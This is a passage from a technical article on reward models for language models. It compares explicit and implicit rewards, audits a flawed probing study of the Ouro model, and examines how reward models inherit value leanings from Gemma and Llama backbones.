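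Suppose the training pair is "yes" over "no" and the test pair is "certainly" over "nope". With one-token replies, the implicit reward is computed from the state at the end of the request, which is the same for both replies. The gap between their rewards therefore depends only on how far training has moved the two tokens' vectors. Training on "yes" and "no" moves only those two tokens' vectors, so the gap between "certainly" and "nope" stays at zero and test accuracy stays at 50%, however long training lasts and however well the backbone represents the words' meanings.

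The explicit head reads the state after the reply. A training step changes the score of a new reply in proportion to h_new·(h_preferred − h_rejected), the product from the start of this section, so if the backbone places "certainly" near "yes", training that raises the score of "yes" also raises the score of "certainly". The theorem guarantees that the head will eventually rank correctly every test pair that the maximum-margin separator ranks correctly. This separator is the smallest w that puts each preferred training reply at least one point above its rival. The guarantee depends on how the states are arranged, and the explicit head would also fail if they were arranged badly. Choosing the smallest w again favors large-scale features, even with no penalty in the loss. In the confounded example, the separator credits accuracy with 0.1 and the offer with 0.9.

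The researchers tested the prediction with requests that ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four agreeing replies and four disagreeing ones, trained explicit and implicit rewards on 80 requests to prefer agreement, and then tested both on paraphrases. Across four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, both kinds of reward scored 100% on the original wording. On the paraphrases, the explicit rewards still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%, far below chance. The one-token theorem does not predict a score that low. In longer replies, raising the probability of one wording can lower that of another with the same meaning, because the two compete for the same place in the text. Before any reward training, the original states already put the paraphrases on the correct side of the separator, always for the aligned models and about 97% of the time for the base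 models. Pretraining alone supplied nearly all of the similarity that the explicit reward relied on.

In larger tests, six aligned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters learned from 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs or 1,000 mathematics pairs. The table gives average accuracy.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same kind of pair | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated replies | 66.5% | 60.2% |
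| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind of pair | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

These experiments trained every weight, including the backbone, so the theorem's prediction about wording holds outside its assumptions. The advantage of explicit rewards does not extend to new subjects. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit rewards were clearly better on code and on one of two mathematics sets, which the theory does not explain.

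One rival explanation is that an implicit reward model must be able to write good replies as well as recognise them. The researchers tested this on a graph puzzle whose solution is a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward models learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones, though they could not write a single valid route. The difference also remained when the researchers read the states of all the reply's tokens or left out the old model's probabilities.

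An explicit head is better at carrying the annotators' choices over to new wording, but its scores then reflect the backbone as well as the annotators. This is because the head relies on which replies the backbone represents as similar. If the backbone represents a frank refusal and a rude one similarly, a label against the rude one will lower the scores of both. The theorem does not apply directly to the implicit rewards that Christian and colleagues computed from two existing models, because nobody fitted those rewards to preference pairs. In these rewards, very unlikely tokens can have large log ratios that mean little, so Christian and colleagues weighted the ratios by the tokens' probabilities before ranking them.

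### Training the backbone as well

Training the backbone lets the labels change h, but the starting model keeps much of its influence. If training moves the weights only slightly, the change in a reply's reward is approximately the sum, over all the weights, of each weight's change times the reward's sensitivity to it. This approximation is again a linear head, but its inputs are billions of sensitivities instead of a few thousand state entries, and the starting model fixes all of them. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) compared the approximation with real training on 14 language tasks and found that it often described the course of training well when the task was phrased as a prompt. But *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) summarises the earlier work as showing such behaviour under specific conditions on the prompts and the scale of training.

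With more labels, training can also change which distinctions the language model's states represent. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, compared a nonlinear head on frozen Gemma-2B-it with a fully trained reward model, using pairs from Unified-Feedback. With 40,000 training pairs, the frozen version reached 63.9% accuracy on held-out pairs and the trained one 68.8%. With 400,000, the frozen version reached 63.8% and the trained one 72.1%. The extra labels evidently contained information that the head could not use with the frozen states. A better base model can still matter more than being able to train the whole model. Sun and colleagues found that small heads on Gemma 2B's states beat reward models made by training the much weaker GPT-2 in every setting they tried, with label error rates from about 5% to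 45%.

Training the backbone does not resolve confounding. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) found that when several features predict the label equally well, a network may strengthen mainly one of them, usually the one that was easiest to read out before training. It can suppress the others, even some that predict the label perfectly. Weakly encoded features may also be slow to recover. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) shows mathematically that, in simple linear networks, one step of training the features mostly undoes the ridge penalty's shrinkage along the strongest directions but leaves the weak ones shrunk. *LEVI* (2024) proves for a linear model that if the new data never vary a feature, training can leave the old model's reliance on it intact. The resulting model can then depend on misleading features from both the old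 training and the new.

Yang and colleagues also tried to preserve the backbone's original abilities. They kept its text-generating layer and trained it to write the preferred replies while the reward head learned from the same hidden states. With 400,000 pairs, this raised accuracy on Unified-Feedback only from 72.1% to 73.2%, but raised it from 73.4% to 79.8% on HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Ordinary reward training had apparently damaged structure in the hidden states that helps with unfamiliar pairs. Protecting that structure improves predictions of human choices, and probably also preserves more of any leanings the backbone already had.

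## How well heads on frozen models predict human choices

Heads on frozen models have matched the recorded human choice in about 55 to 66% of HH-RLHF pairs, where guessing would match 50%. The only much higher figure, 95.2%, was an error in the first version of Kirin's study of Ouro. The corrected study gives 63.9% for the same head. The mistakes behind the error are easy to make, and the inflated figure helped persuade Kirin that the head was measuring the model's own values.

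### The Ouro study and its correction

Ouro is a looped language model, meaning it passes its vectors through the same stack of layers several times. With four passes, each token gets four vectors of 2,048 entries. Kirin kept the model frozen and fitted three kinds of head to these vectors. One was a linear probe on the difference between two replies. Another was a linear probe on a single reply, which predicted whether the annotator had preferred or rejected it. The third, the evaluator, was a neural network with about 4.7 million weights that took both replies together and gave one score, positive when it favoured the first reply.

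In version 1 (April 2026), the evaluator was right on 95.2% of 8,552 test pairs, and the pair probe was right on 84.5% of its own test. The single-reply probe scored 21.75%, far below chance. Kirin concluded that Ouro represents preference mainly as a relation between two replies. Because annotators disagree on an estimated 25 to 30% of such pairs and ordinary reward models reach only 72 to 75%, Kirin interpreted the 95.2% in version 1 as consistency with Ouro's "own learned value system" rather than agreement with annotators.

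Version 2 (July 2026) withdrew that reading and corrected the figures:

| Head | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 95.2% | 63.9% |
| Linear probe on both replies | 84.5% | 56.5% |
| Linear probe on a single reply | 21.75% | 54.2% |

Two separate faults explain the changes: the order of the replies, and leakage between training and test.

### The order of the replies

Version 1's test always put the preferred reply first, so a positive score always counted as correct. An evaluator that ignored the text and always favoured the first reply would have scored 100%. One of Kirin's early evaluators did this, giving about +13 to every pair. Kirin found the problem by swapping the replies and seeing that the score hardly changed.

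The final evaluator had a milder form of the same problem. It scored 94.8% with the preferred reply first and 19.5% when Kirin swapped the order of the replies in the same pairs, so it chose whichever reply came first on at least 75% of pairs.

Scoring each pair in both orders separates the effect of content from the effect of order. Half the sum of the two scores is the part due to order, and half the difference is the part due to content. Suppose the evaluator gives +1.0 with the preferred reply first and +1.6 with the rejected reply first. The order part is 1.3 and the content part is −0.3, so the evaluator scores the rejected reply higher on content alone. Version 1 would have counted this pair as correct because +1.0 is positive. In version 2's audit, the order part averaged +1.26 and was typically 1.5 times as large as the content part. When Kirin counted only the sign of the content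 part, accuracy fell to 63.9%.

Version 1 checked for this, but with the wrong statistic. Kirin compared the scores in the two orders and found a correlation of −0.94, close to the −1 of an evaluator that judges only content. But a correlation stays the same when a constant is added to every score, so it can't reveal a constant lean toward the first reply. Kirin had also measured the lean, but dismissed it as harmless as long as the order stayed the same.

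Version 1's measurements after each epoch (one pass through the training data) already pointed to the problem:

| Epoch | Accuracy, preferred reply first | Average lean toward the first reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.3% | +0.52 |
| 2 | 95.2% | +1.26 |
| 3 | 89.5% | +0.82 |
| 4 | 67.2% | −0.11 |
| 5 | 62.4% | −0.19 |

Accuracy rises and falls with the lean. Kirin had attributed the decline after epoch 2 to overfitting. Training accuracy at that epoch, measured with the replies in random order, was 64%, which was much closer to the truth than 95.2%, though Kirin had dismissed it as artificially low.

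The cause of the lean is unclear. Version 1 describes swapping the replies at random during training, which should have discouraged the lean, but version 2 states that the preferred reply also came first in training. A linear head with no constant term, applied to the difference between two vectors, can't develop such a lean because swapping the replies only reverses the sign of its score.

### Pairs that leaked from training into the test

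The linear pair probe had a different fault. For each pair, Kirin made one row from the difference d between the preferred and rejected replies, and another from −d with the opposite label. Kirin then split the rows between training and test sets without keeping each pair's two rows together. If d was in the training set and −d in the test set, training on d in effect gave the probe the answer for −d, because any weights w that make w·d positive also make w·(−d) negative.

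The probe could therefore score well by memorising. Version 1 fitted it to about 1,000 examples, each with at least 2,048 entries. A linear probe with more weights than examples can usually fit any labels, including random ones. When Kirin kept pairs whole, with 32,000 for training and 8,000 for testing, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 56.5%.

A similar leak affected the single-reply probe, but lowered its score. For 74% of the replies in its test set, the other reply from the same pair was in the training set. Two replies in a pair follow the same conversation, so their vectors are probably similar, but their labels are always opposite. A probe that had memorised one reply as preferred would therefore tend to misclassify the other as preferred. Without the leak, the probe scored 54.2%, a little above chance.

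This removes most of the evidence that Ouro represents preference as a relation. In version 2, the pair probe still beats the single-reply probe by 2.3 points, but the single-reply probe has a harder task. It must apply one threshold to replies from every conversation, and preference labels do not make scores comparable between requests. When Kirin used its scores only to rank the two replies in each pair, it reached 55.5%, one point behind the pair probe. A linear pair probe also scores each reply separately and subtracts one score from the other, so even a larger advantage would mainly show that differences are better training data.

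Kirin had split its data correctly, so a check for leaks would not have revealed the evaluator's lean. Swapping the replies would not have revealed the linear probe's leak, because that probe's score always reverses exactly when the replies are swapped.

On the corrected figures, the evaluator still scores about seven points higher than the linear pair probe. The two were not tested on the same pairs, but a gap that large suggests that a weighted sum misses some of the information about people's choices in the frozen states.

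### Whether the head measured Ouro's values

Even if the 95.2% had been correct, it would not have established version 1's interpretation. Test accuracy measures how often the head agrees with the annotators' recorded choices. A head that followed Ouro's values would lose accuracy wherever those values differed from the annotators'.

A head's accuracy can exceed the rate at which annotators agree with each other, because the head can learn the majority view while each annotator sometimes departs from it. But disagreement still limits accuracy. If a share p of annotators would choose reply A, two of them disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and the best possible guess is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. If annotators disagree 25% of the time on average, a head that sees only the text can match at most about 85% of the labels. At 30%, the limit is about 82%. So if Kirin's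 estimate of disagreement was roughly right, a score of 95.2% was a sign of a faulty test.

Version 1 also inspected some of the evaluator's errors and found cases where the evaluator scored a refusal higher but the annotator had chosen the other reply. Kirin took these as signs of Ouro's values, but the labels could have produced the same errors. HH-RLHF's workers often rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so a head could learn from them to favour refusals, even in pairs where a particular worker did not. To tell the two explanations apart, Kirin would have needed at least to run the same pairs through a head on Ouro's base model, and preferably also to record which replies Ouro itself chose, but Version 1 did neither.

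Ouro's developers describe no training on human preferences, which the argument also assumed had taken place. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the Thinking model as the base model plus supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The 8.3 million examples consist of 3.5 million on mathematics, 3.2 million on code, about 808,000 on science and about 767,000 conversations. The developers then tried reinforcement learning, using problems with checkable answers rather than human preferences, and found no significant gain over the fine-tuned model.

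Ouro could still have picked up preferences indirectly. Example answers can carry the preferences of whoever wrote or selected them, and the base model had already trained on question-and-answer data from more than 20 fine-tuning sets. When Zhu and colleagues gave the Thinking model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the replies, only about one reply (0.3%) received the worst rating. Ouro therefore plausibly tends to refuse harmful requests, but Kirin's experiment doesn't measure that tendency.

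Version 2 makes one comparison between models, testing the evaluator with three versions of Ouro on a sample of 200 pairs. With each version, the evaluator's accuracy on content was between 58% and 60%, and its accuracy when the preferred reply came first was about 95%. The lean toward the first reply evidently came from the evaluator and did not depend on which version supplied the vectors. Differences of a few points in what the versions represent could easily go unnoticed in a sample this small.

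### Other heads on the same human choices

Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, report that a linear reward model matched 66% of human choices on HH-RLHF. By default, their method uses vectors from BGE, a sentence encoder. A sentence encoder represents the meaning of a text as a vector but doesn't write replies, so it doesn't choose between replies itself. If a linear model on such vectors can reach 66%, we don't need to appeal to Ouro's values to explain why Kirin's evaluator reached 63.9%.

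| Source | Model that supplied the states | What the pairs trained | Human choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galatolo and Beloucif | Qwen 3 0.6B | Linear probe | 57.7% |
| Kirin, version 2 | Ouro-2.6B | Linear probe | 56.5% |
| Kirin, version 2 | Ouro-2.6B | Evaluator | 63.9% |
| Gao and Yang | BGE by default | Linear reward model | 66% |
| Gao and Yang | GPT-2 | All of GPT-2 | 62% |

The rows can't be used to rank backbones, because the studies used different test samples and very different amounts of training data. Galatolo and Beloucif used 500 labelled pairs, Kirin's evaluator was trained on 50,000, and Gao and Yang had 160,800 available.

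The four-point lead over GPT-2, which Gao and Yang present as support for linear reward models, doesn't show that freezing a model is better than training it, because the two rows start from different models and GPT-2 is old and weak. If the test used the 1,000 pairs that Gao and Yang sampled for evaluation, the lead is also barely larger than expected from chance. When Yang and colleagues compared frozen and trained versions of the same model on another dataset, training the whole model was clearly better once there were enough pairs to train on.

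The study of stored vectors by Sun and colleagues also uses HH-RLHF, but only its requests. Language models wrote ten new replies to each of 40,000 requests per task. A reward model, rather than people, supplied the labels, so the results do not belong in the table. The researchers added errors to these labels to imitate careless annotators. To test a head, they had it score 500 replies to each of 2,000 requests, then checked how closely its ranking matched the reward model's and how good its top choice was.

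This design lets the researchers measure exactly how label errors affect a head, because they know the "true" score of every reply. Storing the vectors also let them train and test 12,000 heads in less than a day on ordinary processors. They found that averaging the scores of ten heads helped most when the labels were poor and much less when only about 5% were wrong.

### Probing for separate qualities

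A single accuracy figure doesn't show which qualities a head detects. Huo and colleagues built a benchmark, MRMBench, that tests six qualities separately: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They freeze a finished reward model and train a linear classifier on its states to predict a label for a single reply. In the easier version, each quality has two classes, such as harmful and harmless. They train the classifiers on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 replies and test them on about 1,000.

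They also tested language models that had not trained as reward models:

| Model | Reward training | Harmlessness | Average of six qualities |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | 80.4% | 75.2% |
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | Yes | 90.9% | 79.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | No | 68.6% | 68.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Yes | 67.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B | No | 68.7% | 69.2% |
| RM-Gemma-2B | Yes | 54.5% | 74.4% |

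The averages suggest that reward training raises classifiers' average scores by about four to eight points. But some scores look suspicious. Five reward models, with between 2 and 8 billion parameters, all score exactly 90.9% on complexity. UltraRM-13B has the same six scores as RM-Gemma-2B, to within a tenth of a point, but in a different order. Such coincidences would be likely if most test replies belonged to one class and the classifiers always chose it. In that case, a classifier could average more than 70% without reading anything useful from the model's states. The averages would be much easier to interpret next to the score for always choosing the more common class.

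The harmlessness scores are more informative because they vary widely. They show that preference training evidently doesn't make every quality easier to predict. The reward model built on LLaMA-3.1 scored ten points higher than the original model, while RM-Mistral-7B gained nothing. RM-Gemma-2B scored 14 points below a Gemma model without reward training, although the two come from different generations of Gemma.

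MRMBench fits a separate classifier for each quality, with its own weights. The reward model's final layer may give that quality a large weight, a small one or none. A high score on harmlessness therefore shows that the model's hidden states distinguish harmful replies from harmless ones, but not that the distinction affects the reward.

### Higher accuracy and better choices of reply

Developers often use a reward to pick the best of several replies, but a head that is more accurate on pairs may not make better picks. Suppose a head ranks 16 replies and puts 15 of them in the right order, but ranks the worst reply first because it overrates one of that reply's features. The head would pick the worst reply even though its accuracy is 87.5%, since it is wrong on only the 15 of 120 pairs that include that reply.

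*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026) tested this with linear heads on frozen Qwen3-VL models, which process both images and text. Each training pair set an image's real caption against an altered copy, such as one that changed a red fence to blue. Nobody chose between replies to make these pairs. The researchers used human labels only in a benchmark for deciding which layer to read.

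On the 32-billion-parameter model, the head roughly equalled GPT-4o on two preference benchmarks and beat it by 6.6 points on a third, VL-RewardBench. So a head can agree well with preference labels without being trained on any, and high agreement doesn't show that a head's accuracy comes from such labels. But the frozen model contained more information than the head extracted. On the one benchmark where the researchers also used the backbone itself as a judge, it beat the head by 4.7 points. Reading a middle layer instead of the last one also raised accuracy by 5.8 points on the 4-billion-parameter model. If the same holds for text, heads that read only the final layer understate how well frozen states can predict human choices.

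Benchmark accuracy predicted poorly how useful a head would be. Two heads trained on different kinds of alteration had similar benchmark scores but differed by 6.4 points in identifying replies that described things not in the image. The researchers then used heads to choose among 16 candidate replies to each of 2,500 requests, and the heads' benchmark rank did not predict the quality of their choices.

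In the most striking failure, one head was trained on pairs that seemed sensible, learning to prefer captions written by people over captions the model had written for the same images. It agreed with the benchmark's labels only 36% of the time, and in every test of choosing among candidates it picked captions with more invented objects. The head had apparently learned to distinguish human captions from model captions, which differ in length and style as well as accuracy.

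## Values a reward model takes from the model it is built on

Accuracy in predicting human choices doesn't measure how much of a score comes from the underlying language model. A more direct test is to build reward models on different language models, train them on the same preference pairs, and compare their rewards. Christian and colleagues did this with Llama and Gemma. The rewards differed consistently, and it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to bring them close together.

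### Scoring every one-word answer

Their method, exhaustive token search, comes from an earlier study by an overlapping team, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025). In that study, the researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", gave the reward model every token in its vocabulary as a reply, and sorted the tokens by reward. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3 about 128,000, including word fragments, emoji and pieces of code. Because the search covers every token, it is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token answer.

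They searched ten open reward models from RewardBench, a public leaderboard. Four were built on Gemma and six on Llama. The ten include the "Love" and "Freedom" models mentioned earlier. Of these two, the Gemma-based model gave its highest reward to "LOVE" (4.56), followed by "felicity", and ranked "wonder" and "hope" highly. The Llama-based model put "freedom" first (3.36), with "opportunity", "discovery" and "experience" near the top.

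The bottoms of the two lists differed even more. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest rewards to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model mostly to fragments of code. The 2025 paper suggested that training for harmlessness had affected the Gemma-based model more, and training for helpfulness the Llama-based one. But according to the 2026 paper, the two models had the same preference data, so that explanation is doubtful. Both models also gave very low rewards to some words for minority groups. The preference labels are a more plausible source here, since such words often appear in rejected replies, although the pretraining text could have contributed.

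The 2025 study measured the effect of the base model by comparing the token rankings of every pair of the ten reward models. The 2026 paper reports that sharing a base model explained 27% of the variance in how similar the rankings were. But when the 2025 analysis also accounted for the models' positions on RewardBench, the effect of the base model became small and was not significant at the usual 5% level. The two effects are difficult to separate because RewardBench position and base model are correlated in this sample. Three of the four Gemma-based models ranked second, third and fifth, while all the Llama-based ones ranked between tenth and twentieth. Those three Gemma-based models were also larger, with 27 billion parameters each, compared with at most 8 billion for the Llama-based ones.

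### Agency and communion

The 2026 study replaced impressions of the top tokens with word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated to measure two themes, agency and communion, in ordinary text. Agency words, such as "success" and "capability", concern individual goals, and communion words, such as "friends" and "love", concern relationships. Some entries were stems, such as "achiev*". Christian and colleagues completed these by hand because an automatic search for words beginning with "win" would have added "winter".

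They also expanded the single question to 54 versions. Half asked for the best thing and half for the worst. Each half combined three adjectives, three scopes ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and three ways of requesting one word. For each reward model and question, they took the median rank of the words in each category.

When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When it was about the worst thing, both differences reversed. A model that simply gave high rewards to certain familiar words would not show this reversal, because it would favour those words whatever the question.

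The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43 on Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread within the groups. If the results followed bell curves, a random result from one family would fall on the expected side of a random result from the other about 61% of the time, so the two families overlap a good deal. In their top ten tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so they also put more communion words than agency words at the top, and they prefer agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based models.

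A second set of word lists, covering five moral themes, gave less consistent results. When the question asked for the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. When it asked for the worst thing, only the difference on care clearly reversed. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the family that ranked the words higher as the best thing also ranked them higher as the worst, which looks more like a preference for the words themselves than a judgement about what is good.

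### The same difference in the language models' probabilities

If the reward models inherited this difference, the language models they started from should show it too. Christian and colleagues took 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies and ranked them by the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave them as answers. Both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal when the prompt asked for the worst thing. Based on the reported statistics, the three-way pattern accounts for about 22% of the variation left unexplained by the other factors in the tuned models, and about 17% in the pretrained ones. Instruction tuning may have sharpened the difference, but most of it was already present in the pretrained models.

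They then computed the implicit reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. To keep junk tokens, which neither model would ever write, from reaching the top, they multiplied each log ratio by the token's average probability in the two models:

score = ½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is Gemma's probability for the token and q is Llama's. They call this the mixture-weighted log ratio. The probabilities in the next table are invented, but the first two rows give scores close to the published ones, which are 0.504 for "Freedom" and −0.386 for "Love".

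| Token | Gemma (p) | Llama (q) | Log ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.02 | 0.34 | 2.83 | 0.51 |
| Love | 0.78 | 0.40 | −0.67 | −0.39 |
| A junk token | 0.000000000001 | 0.00000001 | 9.21 | 0.00000005 |

For "Freedom", the average probability of 0.18 and the log ratio of 2.83 multiply to give a score of 0.51. The log ratio alone would rank the junk token far above "Freedom". The scores are easy to misread. "Love" has a strongly negative score even though this imaginary Llama writes it more often than "Freedom", because Gemma writes "Love" more often than Llama does.

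To check the measure, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience". On questions it had not trained on, all ten words had the highest weighted scores. But the fine-tuning made a large, deliberate change, using 50 passes over 360 examples, so the check provides little evidence about whether the measure can detect subtler ones.

In the comparison of real models, "Freedom" had the highest score of about 85,000 shared tokens. "Love" had the second lowest, above only a Markdown symbol for bold text. The second-highest token was "That", presumably from replies beginning "That's a difficult question", so the measure reflects habits of phrasing as well as values. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew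 with model size. Larger models may differ more in their values, or they may just concentrate more probability on a single answer. Replacing the smallest Gemma with the largest, while keeping Llama 3.2 3B, raised the score of "Freedom" from 0.50 to 1.29, which can only happen if the larger Gemma gives "Freedom" a lower probability.

### Training on identical pairs

The ten public reward models differ in size, developer and training data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, and trained both on the same preference pairs with the same settings. Some runs used about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, and the others used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. Each run went through its data twice and changed the backbone only through small added matrices.

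In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint, after 1,000 steps. It then narrowed as the Gemma-based model raised its rewards for words like "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its rewards for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy". The rankings of agency and communion words settled about a third of the way through training, but a gap remained to the end.

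Across the runs, more data meant a smaller gap, and Christian and colleagues estimate that it takes around 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate it. They found that the source of the data mattered little. But in the Skywork run, the gap did not narrow further after the first third, when the models had seen about 51,000 comparisons, even though the remaining pairs were new. If only quantity mattered, the gap would probably have kept narrowing. Either the source matters more than it appears to, or the results vary from run to run. The experiment can't show how much they vary because it has only one final model for each base and amount of data. Heavier training might also move the rewards further, since the learning rate was a twentieth of the one used for the Gemma model that scored authority highly.

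The 100,000 figure also does not carry over to other models. In an exploratory run, a reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with Llama did not narrow during the Skywork training and may have widened. The gap remained after training on 106,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback.

A large gap also remained between two reward models that Yang and colleagues had trained on more than 630,000 pairs and then on the Skywork pairs. Their method helps to preserve the backbone's original hidden states and may preserve its leanings too, but Christian and colleagues did not test this by training matching models without it. The "Love" and "Freedom" models came from the same developer and have the method in their names, so the difference between them, though the most memorable example, may be larger than ordinary reward training would leave.

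Preference data can also carry the habits of a model family. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models are sensitive to the styles of particular language models, and noted that text from Llama, Qwen and Gemma is common in public preference sets. The controlled runs used the same labels and replies for both backbones, so the data alone can't have produced the gap. But a backbone might still respond differently to text from its own family.

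An experiment on language models suggests why ordinary preference pairs leave such leanings in place. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B on political survey answers, in proportions from all Republican to all Democratic. They then trained each copy again on new mixtures. Supervised fine-tuning on a roughly even mixture brought every copy close to neutral. Direct preference optimization (Rafailov and colleagues) on an even mixture left the copies near where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral.

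Most preference pairs don't bear on whether freedom matters more than love, and in that respect they resemble the even mixture. The comparison is loose, though, because direct preference optimization, unlike ordinary reward-model training, measures reward relative to a reference model, usually the starting one, and this could itself explain the persistence.

### Pretraining or alignment training

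The title of the 2026 paper attributes the biases to pretraining, but every reward model in its controlled runs started from an instruction-tuned checkpoint. Although those runs show that the starting model matters, they can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of alignment training.

The main evidence that the difference began in pretraining therefore comes from the 82 nouns, on which the pretrained Gemma and Llama already differed in the expected direction before any declared alignment training. This evidence is good, but it comes from one pair of small models. The comparison across 21 pairings used only instruction-tuned models. Pretraining data can also include replies from aligned models, so a pretrained model may already have learned from aligned text.

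Alignment training also changed which answers the models ranked highly. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues looked at the most likely answers from several Gemma models. "God", "Pizza" and "Chocolate" ranked near the top for the base models, but not for the instruction-tuned ones or the reward models. A reward model built on an instruction-tuned Gemma would have started from a model that already ranked these answers lower.

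The 2025 study also found a possible trace of pretraining unrelated to values. Reward models tended to give higher scores to words that are common in English. Common words also tend to be positive, so the researchers controlled for sentiment. The effect remained significant in five of the ten models for the greatest thing and in eight for the worst. The researchers suspect that it comes from the base model, where word frequency matters for predicting text. However, the reward models could also have learned it from the preference data if annotators tended to choose plainly worded replies.

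One-word answers are a narrow test of values. People rarely ask a chatbot for the greatest thing ever, and a reward model trained on long replies has had little training on single words. The 2026 paper cites a search for longer high-scoring replies as preliminary evidence that the findings generalise. That search, from the 2025 study, replaces one token at a time to raise the reward. Its best answers to the original question were "LIFE." (three tokens) and "LOVE" (two tokens), both in bold type. But the searches ran on a single Gemma-based reward model, so they don't show that the difference between Gemma and Llama also appears in longer answers. Neither study compared how the two families score pairs of full replies in which one stresses independence and the other stresses relationships.

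### Features that reward models reuse

A reward model may inherit values from its language model because preference training mostly changes the weights given to features the language model already has. Researchers can examine this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning, such as bold text or an apology.

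*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, an online study of a preference model with about 7 billion parameters, proposes that most features come from pretraining and that preference training makes use of them. It labels this an unsubstantiated hypothesis, and its experiments did not test it because they had no dictionary of features from the original language model for comparison. The experiments do show that some of the features behind a reward are simple. Removing a feature for "I don't know" raised one reply's reward from 4.79 to 6.02. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its reward, and web addresses lowered rewards sharply.

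The labels explain quite well why the reward model penalises web addresses. A reader of the study counted the pairs in HH-RLHF where "https://" appeared in only one reply, and found it in the rejected reply 940 times and in the preferred one 199 times. A model pretrained on web text surely could already recognise an address, so here the backbone probably supplied the feature and the annotators' choices gave it a negative weight. The study examined only the 2,000 pairs with the largest differences in reward, and the features it found never fully explained those differences.

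Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) made direct measurements in *SteerRM*, using dictionaries fitted to the base model Llama-3.1-8B to reconstruct the hidden states of reward models built on the Llama 3.1 family. The reconstructions were good in layers 0 to 9 and much worse above that. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so the lower third seems to have kept much of its original representation, while reward training apparently changed the rest. The sharp rise in error may overstate the change, because hidden states also tend to grow in later layers, which inflates the raw error.

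Sun and colleagues next looked for features that respond to Markdown formatting, using 500 pairs of replies with the same content, one formatted and one plain. Most of the strongest features were in layers 1 to 3. They switched off the ten strongest features from one reward model in five other reward models, then tested those five on pairs where the correct reply was plain and the wrong one formatted. Accuracy rose in all five, by 14.2 points in URM and 28.4 points in Tulu. But on pairs where the correct reply had the better formatting, Tulu's accuracy fell from 91.9% to 54.2%. The reward models evidently share features for formatting but rely on them to very different degrees.

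This supports reuse for surface features in early layers. Freedom and love are more abstract, and reward models may represent them mainly in later layers, where the base model's dictionary no longer fit well.

In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) fitted a dictionary to the middle layer of Llama 3 on ordinary web text, froze the dictionary, and trained a linear reward head on its features with about 80,000 Skywork preference pairs. They report better performance than conventional reward models, so features found without preference labels can support a good reward. However, they also trained all the layers below the dictionary, which could have learned to activate its features in new circumstances. *SparseRM* (2025) first selects the dictionary features relevant to preferences, then likewise trains a single-layer head on them.

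The training method may determine whether a model gains new features or reweights old ones. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) fitted one dictionary jointly to a base model and two further-trained versions of it. Supervised fine-tuning introduced many features specific to the tuned model, while reinforcement learning mostly reweighted shared ones. Training a reward model on preference pairs differs from both, and nobody has shown which it resembles more.

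### If the backbone cannot change

Training could change at least part of the backbone in all these reward models. Applying their results to a head on frozen states is therefore an inference, and it depends on how a leaning in the backbone's word probabilities gets into the reward.

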